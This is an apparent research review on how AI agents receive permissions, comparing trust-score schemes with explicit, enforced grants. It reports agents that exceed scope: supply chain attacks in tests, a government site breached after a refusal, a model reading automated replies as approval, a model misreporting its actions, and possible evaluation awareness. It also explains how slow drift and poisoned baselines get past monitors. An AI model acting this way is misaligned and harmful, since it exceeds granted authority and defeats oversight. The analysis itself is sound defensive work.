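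Even 25.9% overstates how much the system could automate. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up 44.5% of participants' choices on average. In the rest, participants asked the assistant to check with them next time. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to decisions that participants were already willing to hand over.

Accuracy also varied a lot by type of data. It was 100% for hobbies but only 59.1% for payment details, where most errors were refusals to share data the user would have shared. Even a correct prediction may be a bad permission, because participants who wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learned their habits perfectly would also learn to share this unneeded data.

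The proposed assistant grants authority when it is confident and otherwise asks the user. Wu and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They tested its predictions but didn't build the software to enforce them.

### Permissions that depend on an agent's record

The remaining systems treat an agent somewhat like a new employee, who starts with little authority and earns more through good work. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon's cloud division describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. The score determines the agent's tier:

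| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Suppose the assistant scores 90 for accuracy, 80 for safety, 85 for consistency, 90 for compliance and 70 for efficiency. Its total is

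0.25 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.15 × 70 = 84

To enter a tier, an agent must score five points above the bottom of the tier's range for the whole window, so an assistant that stayed at 84 could move from "supervised" to "trusted". It would drop back as soon as its score fell to the bottom of the range. This gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

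Safety also has its own minimum score, so a high total can't make up for a dangerous record. An agent loses its tier immediately if its safety score falls below that minimum or if the system detects an injected instruction. How often people reject the agent's proposed actions also limits its safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70.

When an agent leaves probation, the system removes a rule that blocked it from writing, executing and deleting, and broader permissions take effect. AWS describes no human approval for this step. Administrators write the permissions for every tier beforehand, but an agent's score determines when it receives them. Efficiency is part of the score, so an agent with a total score of 74 could reach the "trusted" tier, which requires 76, just by wasting fewer retries. If its efficiency score rose from 70 to 100, its total would rise by 4.5 points to 78.5.

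The design gives each action the lowest tier of any agent in the delegation chain, so a probationary agent can't gain write access by passing work to a trusted one. AWS also plants test cases in live traffic to check for unexpected behaviour. The post describes how such a system could work, but it gives no trial results and so doesn't establish that a good score predicts safe behaviour.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual internet draft, keeps people more involved. It gives an agent five scores between 0 and 1 for whether its stated confidence matches the results, whether it asks for help at the right times, how often it finishes its tasks, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and how well it adapts after a refusal. All five scores come from a signed log that the agent can't edit.

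A new agent starts at 0.5 on each measure, and good scores fade if it stops working. If s₀ is the last score, t is the number of days since then and H is the half-life, a simple rule that meets the draft's requirements is

s(t) = 0.5 + (s₀ − 0.5) × 2^(−t/H)

In Sato's example, an agent scores 0.88 for asking for help at the right times. After 45 days without work, the default half-life for this score, the score has fallen to 0.69.

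The software can recommend a higher authority limit only if the agent has at least 20 sessions on every measure, meets all five thresholds and has no declining score or recent serious failure. A person must then approve the change and issue a new credential. The draft forbids operators from switching off this requirement.

The introduction allows operators to automate reductions after strongly negative signals, but the detailed rules allow this only for the least urgent recommendations. After a serious policy violation, a person has to approve the reduction, even though that is when waiting seems most harmful.

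Progressive Trust recommends increases in an agent's overall limit, which a person must approve, but an operator can let scores grant access within that limit. One of Sato's sample policies lets a booking agent read health data once two of its scores are high enough, if its credential already covers that kind of access. Sato can reasonably describe this as staying within an explicit grant, because a person approved the overall limit. But the agent can now read data that it couldn't read before, and nobody approved that particular change.

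Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that raises and lowers authority automatically. At each interval, it calculates a readiness score from trust T, stability S and risk R:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

With T = 0.70, S = 0.75 and R = 0.20, the score is 0.535, which is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. To rise a level, the agent needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. If its score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the policy immediately cuts its authority to the level that matches the new score.

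The researchers compared the new policy with a symmetric rule that required three consecutive readings to raise or lower the agent's authority. They ran both on the same 100 simulated histories, each with 20 intervals of degraded performance. When performance dropped suddenly, the new policy left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.81 intervals, compared with 9.79 under the symmetric rule. It also began restoring authority after 10.72 intervals of recovery instead of 17.14.

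But when the same decline happened gradually, the agent kept too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. The policy can reduce authority only after a sharp drop. If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, the agent keeps its level throughout. For the slower declines, the policy did slightly worse than never changing the level.

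Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second rule that compares the score with the agent's current level, but they didn't test it. Their experiment used no real agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions, so it tested only the arithmetic of granting and withdrawing authority. It doesn't show that anyone can measure an agent's trustworthiness well enough to supply T.

One organisation can also use another's records of an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the threshold a delegator sets for a particular job. A partner firm might accept the assistant's reputation for formatting reports but not for handling medical records. An agent could inflate a single score by accepting only easy tasks, so the paper suggests that several issuers could each sign a credential for a specific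 skill.

In this proposal, an agent with a good enough reputation can get standing permissions for routine, reversible work, which remain in force between tasks until someone removes them. For high-stakes work, the agent gets access only when it needs it and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues also want a sudden fall in reputation to cancel active tokens along the whole delegation chain. In the customer-database example, a sudden fall in the assistant's reputation would therefore stop the data agent and the query agent as well.

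## Why is observed behaviour an unreliable basis for permission?

A company's mail log may show that an AI assistant sent Bob eleven reports, but not whether anyone with authority over those reports approved. The manager or Bob may have asked for the copies, or the assistant may have taken Bob's address from a sentence in a customer record. The log entries would look the same in each case because they record only deliveries. A gateway that allows a twelfth copy because of the first eleven treats those deliveries as evidence of approval, when it should check whether anyone with authority approved.

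If the first copy was a mistake that nobody noticed, the gateway treats it as a precedent, and each further unnoticed copy makes the next one look more normal. If there were an explicit grant, the copy would still violate it, and someone who found the copy six months later could check it against the grant, whereas an emergent permission gives them nothing to check it against.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request. Some companies let such an assistant use a shared administrator account. With that account, the change would go through and look legitimate, and the log would record the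 account but not who wanted access or whether anybody had approved it.

Even a record that seems to contain an approval can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model often asked for permission before attacking software outside the scope of its test. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The transcript would then contain a question, an answer and an action, much as it would after a real approval, even though no person had approved the action.

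### What fifty clean actions can show

Suppose the company can tell exactly which past actions were violations and only wants to predict future ones. Let p be the probability that an agent does something forbidden on any one action. If p never changes and each action is independent of the others, the probability of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

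(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AWS's design uses a window of fifty actions, which gives a bound of about 5.8%. An agent that breaks the rules about once in every 17 actions could therefore still produce a clean record of that length. Sato's minimum of 20 sessions would give a higher bound if each session counted as one clean observation.

| Clean actions in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets this far |
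|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 60.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero |

For long runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions.

A moving window makes observed behaviour even less reliable as a basis for permission, because an agent that fails can try again. An agent with a 1% failure rate needs an average of 65 actions to complete its first run of fifty clean ones, and an agent with a 5% failure rate needs about 240. If each agent takes 200 actions a day, a system that promotes agents after any clean run of fifty will probably promote even the worse one within a few days.

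The failure rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. An agent that sends one report in a thousand to the wrong colleague has the same failure rate as one that deletes the customer database once in a thousand actions, but the company would presumably treat them differently.

### New tasks, new models and hostile inputs

The small sample isn't a decisive objection, because at 200 actions a day the assistant would reach 3,000 in only 15 days. A bigger problem is assuming that the actions are independent and that conditions don't change. If the assistant misunderstands a grant, it may repeat the mistake throughout a task, so 3,000 actions from ten long tasks may be closer to ten independent observations than to 3,000. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to share its weaknesses, so a clean record across a hundred of them is less reassuring than it seems.

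*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's choices depend on conditions, using 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three standard tools do this through the normal process, with its checks and notifications. The other three are more powerful and do it by, for example, writing directly to the database or overriding every company directory. Any of the six can finish the job, so the agent never needs the powerful ones.

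In the main test, the first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, while a second call would have succeeded. These are the results for eight models with an ordinary prompt, as percentages of scenarios:

| Model | Powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 87.7 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
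| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 19.9 |

When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-8B in 8.1%. The comparison didn't include the five larger models. A company that tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on ten such tasks would have about a 53% chance of never seeing it use a powerful tool, even though the model would use one in most tasks if each standard tool failed once.

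Smaller changes mattered too. As a control, the researchers added a typical response time, which is unrelated to privilege, to each tool's description. DeepSeek's rate of premature use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because it less often gave up without calling any tool. An earlier study had reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, compared with 12.9% here. Differences in settings, tool order and how the model was run could have contributed. A measured rate seems to depend on the whole setup, so it may change if any part of the setup does.

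The agents had permission to use all six tools, so this experiment shows a tendency rather than a failed control. It probably overstates how often the tendency appears in ordinary work, where the standard tools rarely all fail at once, and newer models may do better. But the experiment exposes a weakness in policies written from activity logs. If an agent used the database override when it didn't need to, the log would include the override, and a policy drafted from that log would keep the agent's permission to use it.

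Two models from OpenAI give an even clearer example of a record that doesn't carry over. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the exact counts. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible, whose results appear in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. AISI's simulations then reversed the ranking:

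| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Went beyond scope on a difficult or impossible task (OpenAI) | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Completed an attack outside the test's scope (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

By OpenAI's figures, Astra deserved more authority than Sol, but by AISI's it deserved less. Both could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations, and a company's own tasks may resemble neither. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so its figures don't predict how often a customer would see one. But they show that a model with a perfect score on one test of scope can fail another often. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

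Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, since the model may have acted differently after spotting signs of a simulation. OpenAI's system card also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its results show about other settings. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or take more liberties because nothing seems real. AWS's proposal to plant test cases in live traffic helps only if the agent can't pick them out.

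A model update can invalidate an agent's behavioural record even if the agent keeps its name and credentials. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but it could carry on without asking the user and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

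These reports include no rates, so they can't show how large the regression was. They are still good evidence that a newer version can be worse at respecting limits than the version with the good track record, especially since OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model.

An update can also remove the reason an agent's record was clean. AISI built a hardened imitation of a company network and told three models to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router helped the models, so the result doesn't mean they could break into every company's network. The models were following instructions, so the test measured ability, not a tendency to disobey. But an agent running on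 Sol might have a clean record around a locked system only because it couldn't get in, and that could change if the agent were updated to Astra.

The formula assumes that failures are random, so it does not hold when an attacker can choose when and where to place malicious text. If the assistant has never opened a record containing such text, 3,000 clean actions are almost no evidence of what it will do when it opens one.

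### Scores and baselines that somebody can shift

A system that grants permissions based on a score rewards any behaviour that raises the score. Sato's scores, for example, include how often an agent finishes its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of Parkinson and colleagues' scenarios, because it usually tried each standard tool once, got three errors, stopped and reported the failure. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% and used a powerful tool in most of them. A completion score would favour Qwen, although most security teams would prefer Claude because it stopped. Sato's other measures might correct for this, but only if they were weighted properly.

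A score can also improve a lot when the behaviour barely changes. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description stating the tool's privilege level. Qwen3.5-397B's premature use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all three standard tools rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, it called each standard tool once, got three temporary errors and then used the same powerful tool as before. The benchmark's main score no longer counted this as a failure, although retrying any of the standard tools would have worked.

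Models can produce misleading results without intending to cheat, but they do sometimes cheat. AISI has people read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes to check that forbidden shortcuts haven't inflated the results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated undetected in those results. This is probably the strongest assurance anyone can give, and it takes so much human reading that a company could hardly do the same for every action of every agent. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had done or left out.

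An attacker can use the same weakness to poison a baseline, a system's picture of normal behaviour. Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper published by the internet company Cloudflare, that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. This might not take many repetitions. In the mail gateway example, Bob received 11 of 200 reports, or 5.5%. If the gateway treated any address on at least 5% of reports as a normal recipient, Bob's address would already qualify, and so would an outside address that an attacker got the assistant to copy in on one report in twenty.

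Slow changes can defeat systems that look only for sudden ones. Suppose a monitor keeps a running average of how many customer records the assistant reads each day. It flags any day above 1.5 times the average, and then updates the average:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's total

The average starts at 100. An attacker makes the assistant read exactly 1.5 times the average every day, so the monitor never flags anything. Each day, the average rises by 5%:

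0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05

After 60 days, the average is about 1,870 records a day, and the assistant can read 2,800 in a day without being flagged. A fixed limit of 500 records a day would have blocked it in the fourth week, however normal its reading had come to look.

Pincer, the system with the digital twin, shows that designers can reduce this danger by limiting which parts of the record an attacker can write to. Rathee and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that the adversary has no control over the user and that the user makes safe decisions. If a hurried user approves a bad request, the twin would therefore learn to repeat the mistake, even if no one attacks the twin itself.

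### What two incidents show about missing controls

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public medical spending in an internal test of its abilities. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

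This happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while investigating misbehaviour by its models, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also ask why government systems failed to detect the breach.

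The case shows that at least one agent kept going after a refusal, although nobody outside the investigation knows exactly how. It is weak evidence about how often agents do this, because nobody has published the number of agents that met a similar refusal and stopped.

Unchallenged access is stronger evidence of missing controls than of permission. OpenAI's test setup let an agent take harmful actions on a live government site, the site's restrictions didn't cover every route to the files, and nobody noticed for 54 days. A system that inferred permission from successful, unchallenged access would have treated those 54 days as evidence that the agent was allowed to continue. But the site's explicit refusal didn't protect the files either, so a declared limit is not enough unless the enforcement point checks every route.

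AISI had its own incident in July. Across 122 runs of two cyber tests, it found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, of an agent going beyond the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Someone who checked ten runs at random would have had about a 41% chance of missing every case. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts against real people and organisations as unsuccessful, with no known harm. It does not establish how far the model recognised that the people were real.

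AISI had given the agents live internet access to download tools. The prompt named the networks they could attack, but according to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit rules for using the open internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The limits were partly unclear and the network didn't enforce them, so the 10 runs don't measure only the models' willingness to break rules. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but blocking everything except approved downloads at the network level would have been more reliable than either clearer instructions or a record of good behaviour.

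### Evidence below a declared ceiling

The best reply to all this is that nobody has to choose between trusting an agent's record and ignoring it. An authorised person can declare a ceiling, and the system can use the record to decide how much of that ceiling the agent gets at the moment. If C is the ceiling and L(e) is the level of authority that the evidence e supports, the agent's current authority is

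A = C ∩ L(e)

The agent can never have more than C, however misleading the evidence is. A high score could let the assistant read all the approved records instead of ten at a time, if the manager had agreed to that in advance, but it couldn't let the assistant add Bob as a recipient.

Shi and colleagues give a good reason to use evidence of this kind. A fixed permission stays in force even after malicious text has taken over the agent. They propose a safety margin that divides trust by risk:

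margin = (T_B × T_I) / R

T_B is trust in the information that the agent relies on, T_I is trust in its plan, and R is the risk of the action. The system allows the action if the margin, T_B × T_I / R, is above a high threshold, asks the user if it is between the high and low thresholds, and refuses if it is below the low one. For example, with made-up values of 0.9 for T_B, 0.8 for T_I and 0.4 for R, and thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5, the margin is 1.8 and the system allows the action. If the agent then reads a suspicious file and T_B falls to 0.3, the margin drops to 0.6 and the system refuses. Nobody has shown how to measure these numbers well, and a bad measurement can create authority that nobody granted. A ceiling on the agent's permissions limits such errors to allowing things that an authorised person had already agreed to.

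Observed behaviour is also much stronger statistical evidence for withdrawing authority than for granting it. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time is only about 1.6 times as likely to complete fifty actions without failure as one that fails 1% of the time, but the riskier agent is ten times as likely to fail on any given action. It therefore makes sense to reduce authority quickly after a failure and restore it slowly. Wrongly reducing authority may hold up work, but it usually does less damage than wrongly increasing it.

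Silverlock's model removes permissions when a declared event happens, such as the agent reading protected data, rather than trying to measure trust. In the paper's example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a company channel. When the agent reads protected data, the system closes its connections to the processor and to vendor support but leaves the approved channel open. The system holds back the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. This works the same way whether the agent is reliable, confused or under an attacker's control, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. The removed permissions return only in a newly authorised task.

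The model also uses logs to suggest changes. If an agent keeps failing because it lacks a permission, the system can propose adding it, but a policy owner has to approve the change, which applies only to future tasks. This answers the objection about precedents, because a violation remains a violation until somebody with authority decides otherwise. It doesn't fully answer the objection about poisoned baselines, since an attacker can still fill the log with evidence that misleads the policy owner.

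Narrowing also has weaknesses. An attacker could trigger failures so that the assistant loses access and the company's work stops. Silverlock also points out that an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path. A backup agent might go two years without restoring anything, and if a system removed its restore permission for lack of use, the agent couldn't restore the data when it was needed. Withdrawal happens only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. It couldn't have helped on 18 June, and there would have been nothing to react to during the first 54 days of silence.

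A ceiling also doesn't stop an agent from making poor choices beneath it. If it includes both the normal personnel tool and the database override, the agent can use either. Parkinson and colleagues found that combining privilege labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool cut Qwen3.5-397B's use of powerful tools from 77.2% of scenarios to 39.3%, which is still high given that it never needed them. Leaving the override out of the ceiling would be safer, and the agent would lose nothing because the job never needs it.

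How well the reply works therefore depends mainly on how high the ceiling is. Suppose the manager gives the assistant access to every customer record and every outside address because she expects a low score to keep it away from most of them. Each increase stays within her grant, but the score determines who sees the data, so all the problems with scores return. She should set a ceiling that she would accept even if the assistant used all of that access tomorrow.

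## How can explicit grants be written, registered and enforced?

A ceiling like that has to exist as a record that software can check and the assistant can't change. There is no standard format for one, but recent proposals overlap a good deal. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, gives each agent a "lease" that lists its holder, its task, what it may touch, what changes it may authorise, its budget, its start and expiry times, and a handle for revoking it. Zhou and Zhang want the system to record which version of a policy the user approved. Put together, these ideas suggest the following fields:

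| Field | What it records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | Nobody can check whether that person had it to give |
| Holder | Which agent may use it | Any agent that learns the grant's number can use it |
| Purpose | The task it serves | A reviewer can't tell which job an action belonged to |
| Operations | What the agent may do | A right to read becomes a right to delete |
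| Resources | What it may do it to | A right to read one record covers them all |
| Argument limits | The values allowed in each call | A right to write to Alice covers Bob |
| Right to delegate | Who else may receive it, and how much | The agent passes authority to helpers the manager never considered |
| Expiry | When it ends | It becomes a standing permission |
| Approval reference | Who confirmed it, and when | A draft looks the same as an approved grant |
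| Version | Which edition was in force | Nobody can judge last week's action by last week's rules |
| Status | Active, suspended, used up or revoked | A withdrawn grant keeps working |

Here is the manager's grant for the partner report:

```
{
  "grant": "G-204", "version": 1, "status": "active",
  "issuer": "manager@company.example",
  "holder": "report-assistant",
  "purpose": "partner report, task T-17",
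  "permissions": [
    { "operation": "read_record",
      "resources": "the 40 records approved on 1 December" },
    { "operation": "read_draft",
      "resources": "the draft from T-17",
      "may_delegate_to": "reviewing-agent" },
    { "operation": "send_report",
      "resources": "the final text from T-17",
      "recipient": "alice@partner.example",
      "copies": "none",
      "needs_approval": true }
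  ],
  "expires": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z",
  "approval": "A-91"
}
```

A real grant would list the 40 records by identifier. Each operation has its own resources and limits, because separate lists of operations and resources would allow every combination of the two, including sending Alice the raw customer records.

The list of records is fixed, so if record 18 gains approval on Thursday, the assistant can't read it until the manager issues version 2. This is inconvenient, but it also keeps a wrongly labelled record from becoming readable by accident. Adding Bob would also require a new version with its own approval. The registry would keep version 1, so an auditor could still see which rules applied on Wednesday.

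The purpose is the weakest field. Software can match the task number, but Patil's ambiguous requests showed that the same words can describe an innocent job and a harmful one, so a person has to judge whether an action served the report.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the report is ready at 14:10 on Thursday, the manager has approved the final text, and the assistant calls `send_report`.

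1. Registration took place on Tuesday. A form showed the manager the records, the recipient and the expiry, and she approved them. The registry checked that she had the authority to send these records to the partner firm, and then stored the grant.
2. The software around the model intercepts the call and looks up the grant. It sends the registry the assistant's identity, the task number and every argument, and gets back G-204.
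3. A decision point compares the call with the grant. In Zhu's version, the request must be well formed, the lease must be active, the lease must cover the action, and any precondition must hold. Here, the precondition is approval A-92, which contains a hash of the text the manager read.
4. An issuer creates a token for this one message, valid for two minutes. It names Alice, forbids copies and includes the hash.
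5. The mail service, which is the enforcement point, checks the token's signature and compares its limits with the actual message.
6. A logging service adds an entry with the agent, task, grant, version, time, hashes of the input and output, and references to both approvals.

If the assistant copies in Bob, the decision point refuses the call. If the assistant changes a single figure after the manager's approval, the decision point refuses the call because the hash no longer matches. If a bug lets the assistant swap the file after getting the token, the mail service detects the change.

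The log should get its first entry, marked as pending, before the message leaves. If the mail service then times out, the company at least has a record that the report may have gone out.

Common software for building agents leaves much of the enforcement to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether each call is authorised with its actual arguments. With those defaults, an assistant that has a mail tool can send any message to anyone. The paper proposes a gate that checks every call in ordinary code and refuses it if the check fails.

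### When the registry is wrong or unreachable

The whole system relies on refusing anything the registry doesn't permit. Zhu also applies this rule to agents without a task, which have only a private workspace and some harmless basic functions.

Under this design, the company can stop agents from making further consequential changes by revoking the active leases and issuing no new ones. This works only if every such change goes through the check and nobody can forge a lease. One shared administrator password or one tool that writes directly to the database would defeat it.

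The model may propose a grant, but it must not be able to store one. Otherwise, the sentence "please also copy Bob on any report" could lead it to add Bob to the registry as a recipient. The decision point, the issuer and the mail service would then all work correctly, and Bob would get the report. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, therefore trust the credential issuer, the policy store and an append-only log, and treat the model, everything it reads, its sub-agents and its tool servers as potentially hostile. If a manager approves the model's proposed grants without reading them, the model has almost as much power as if it could write to the registry itself.

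A person can also put the wrong entry in the registry. If the manager picks the wrong Alice from her address book, all six steps succeed and a stranger receives the report. The approval reference only helps the company find out afterwards what happened. A separate company rule could have stopped the message, for example by allowing partner reports to go only to the partner's own domain.

If the registry doesn't respond, the decision point should refuse the request, even though this stops legitimate work. A company could reduce the disruption by checking low-risk read requests against a recent copy of the grants and refusing everything else. Revocation and shutdown shouldn't depend on the same server. Zhu keeps a small independent cache for them, so that they still work when the main records are unavailable.

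### How a correct policy loses its limits

Issuing the credential is probably the easiest place for a good grant to go wrong. The token for the report should contain something like this:

```
"operation": "send_report",
"recipient": "alice@partner.example",
"copies": "none",
"attachment_hash": "(hash of the approved text)"
```

But many services understand only broad scopes, so the issuer might produce this instead:

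```
"scope": "mail.send"
```

The registry still lists Alice, but the mail service will now accept a message to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to the design of OAuth scopes, which cover a type of operation rather than a single operation with specific arguments, so the server treats every action within the scope as equally acceptable.

Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the translation has to meet:

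α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Every effect that the controls allow must be one that the policy permits, which can be written as α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ(M(P)) is the set of all effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

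In the mail example, ⟦P⟧ contains a single kind of effect:

(send, approved text, Alice)

The scope `mail.send` also allows a message to Bob, which α translates as

(send, approved text, Bob)

This isn't in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails as soon as the assistant gets the token, even if it never writes to Bob. That makes the condition a much better test than waiting to see what the assistant does.

The condition works in one direction only, since a mail service that blocked every message would satisfy it perfectly.

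The translation α has to be accurate too. If an address that looks like Alice's is a mailing list that includes Bob, a check that treats it as Alice's will miss the disclosure to Bob. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe what each tool operation can read, send and change, and who can receive the data. A contract blocks useful work if it lists effects the tool can't have, and lets violations through if it omits effects the tool does have. It also needs updating whenever the tool changes. For example, a report formatter that starts sending its input to an outside service has a new effect, even if its name and arguments stay the same.

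When a mail service's permission scopes are too coarse to express a grant, a company can often enforce the grant by putting a gateway in front of the service. The gateway holds the broad credential, checks each message against the grant, and forwards only the permitted ones. This works as long as the agent has no other route to the mail service.

The same problem occurs with code. In an example from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. A classic access token with the `repo` scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every repository the user can access. A narrower token would solve this, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write permission. The company therefore needs a new grant for each task, and few people will write those by hand.

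### Having a model draft the grant

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary code enforce them. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool calls. In simplified notation, one for the assistant might be:

```
allow send_report when recipient == "alice@partner.example"
```

People can also write rules by hand. Progent applies any matching "forbid" rule first, then any matching "allow" rule, and blocks tool calls that match neither. By default, it returns a message explaining the refusal and telling the agent to try other tools or arguments. It can also end the run or ask the user.

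The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Some tasks later need more permissions. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools to the policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.

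Let A(P) be the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows. Progent applies the update automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change requires approval if the new policy allows any call that the old one doesn't. To search for such a call, the check uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Replacing Alice with Bob as an allowed recipient therefore needs approval, even though the number of recipients stays the same. If a malicious email causes the model to propose adding a tool for forwarding the inbox, that change needs approval too.

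Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. With only the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

The solver contributed little to the low attack rates. The experiments simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion, so the approval step never blocked one. The low rates came mostly from the model writing sensible policies and Progent enforcing them. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about GPT-4o on these benchmarks, and the guarantee depends on someone being willing to reject expansions.

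Shi, He and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. This doesn't measure how often Progent wrongly refused a call, because a blocked agent can find another way to finish. They also report that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

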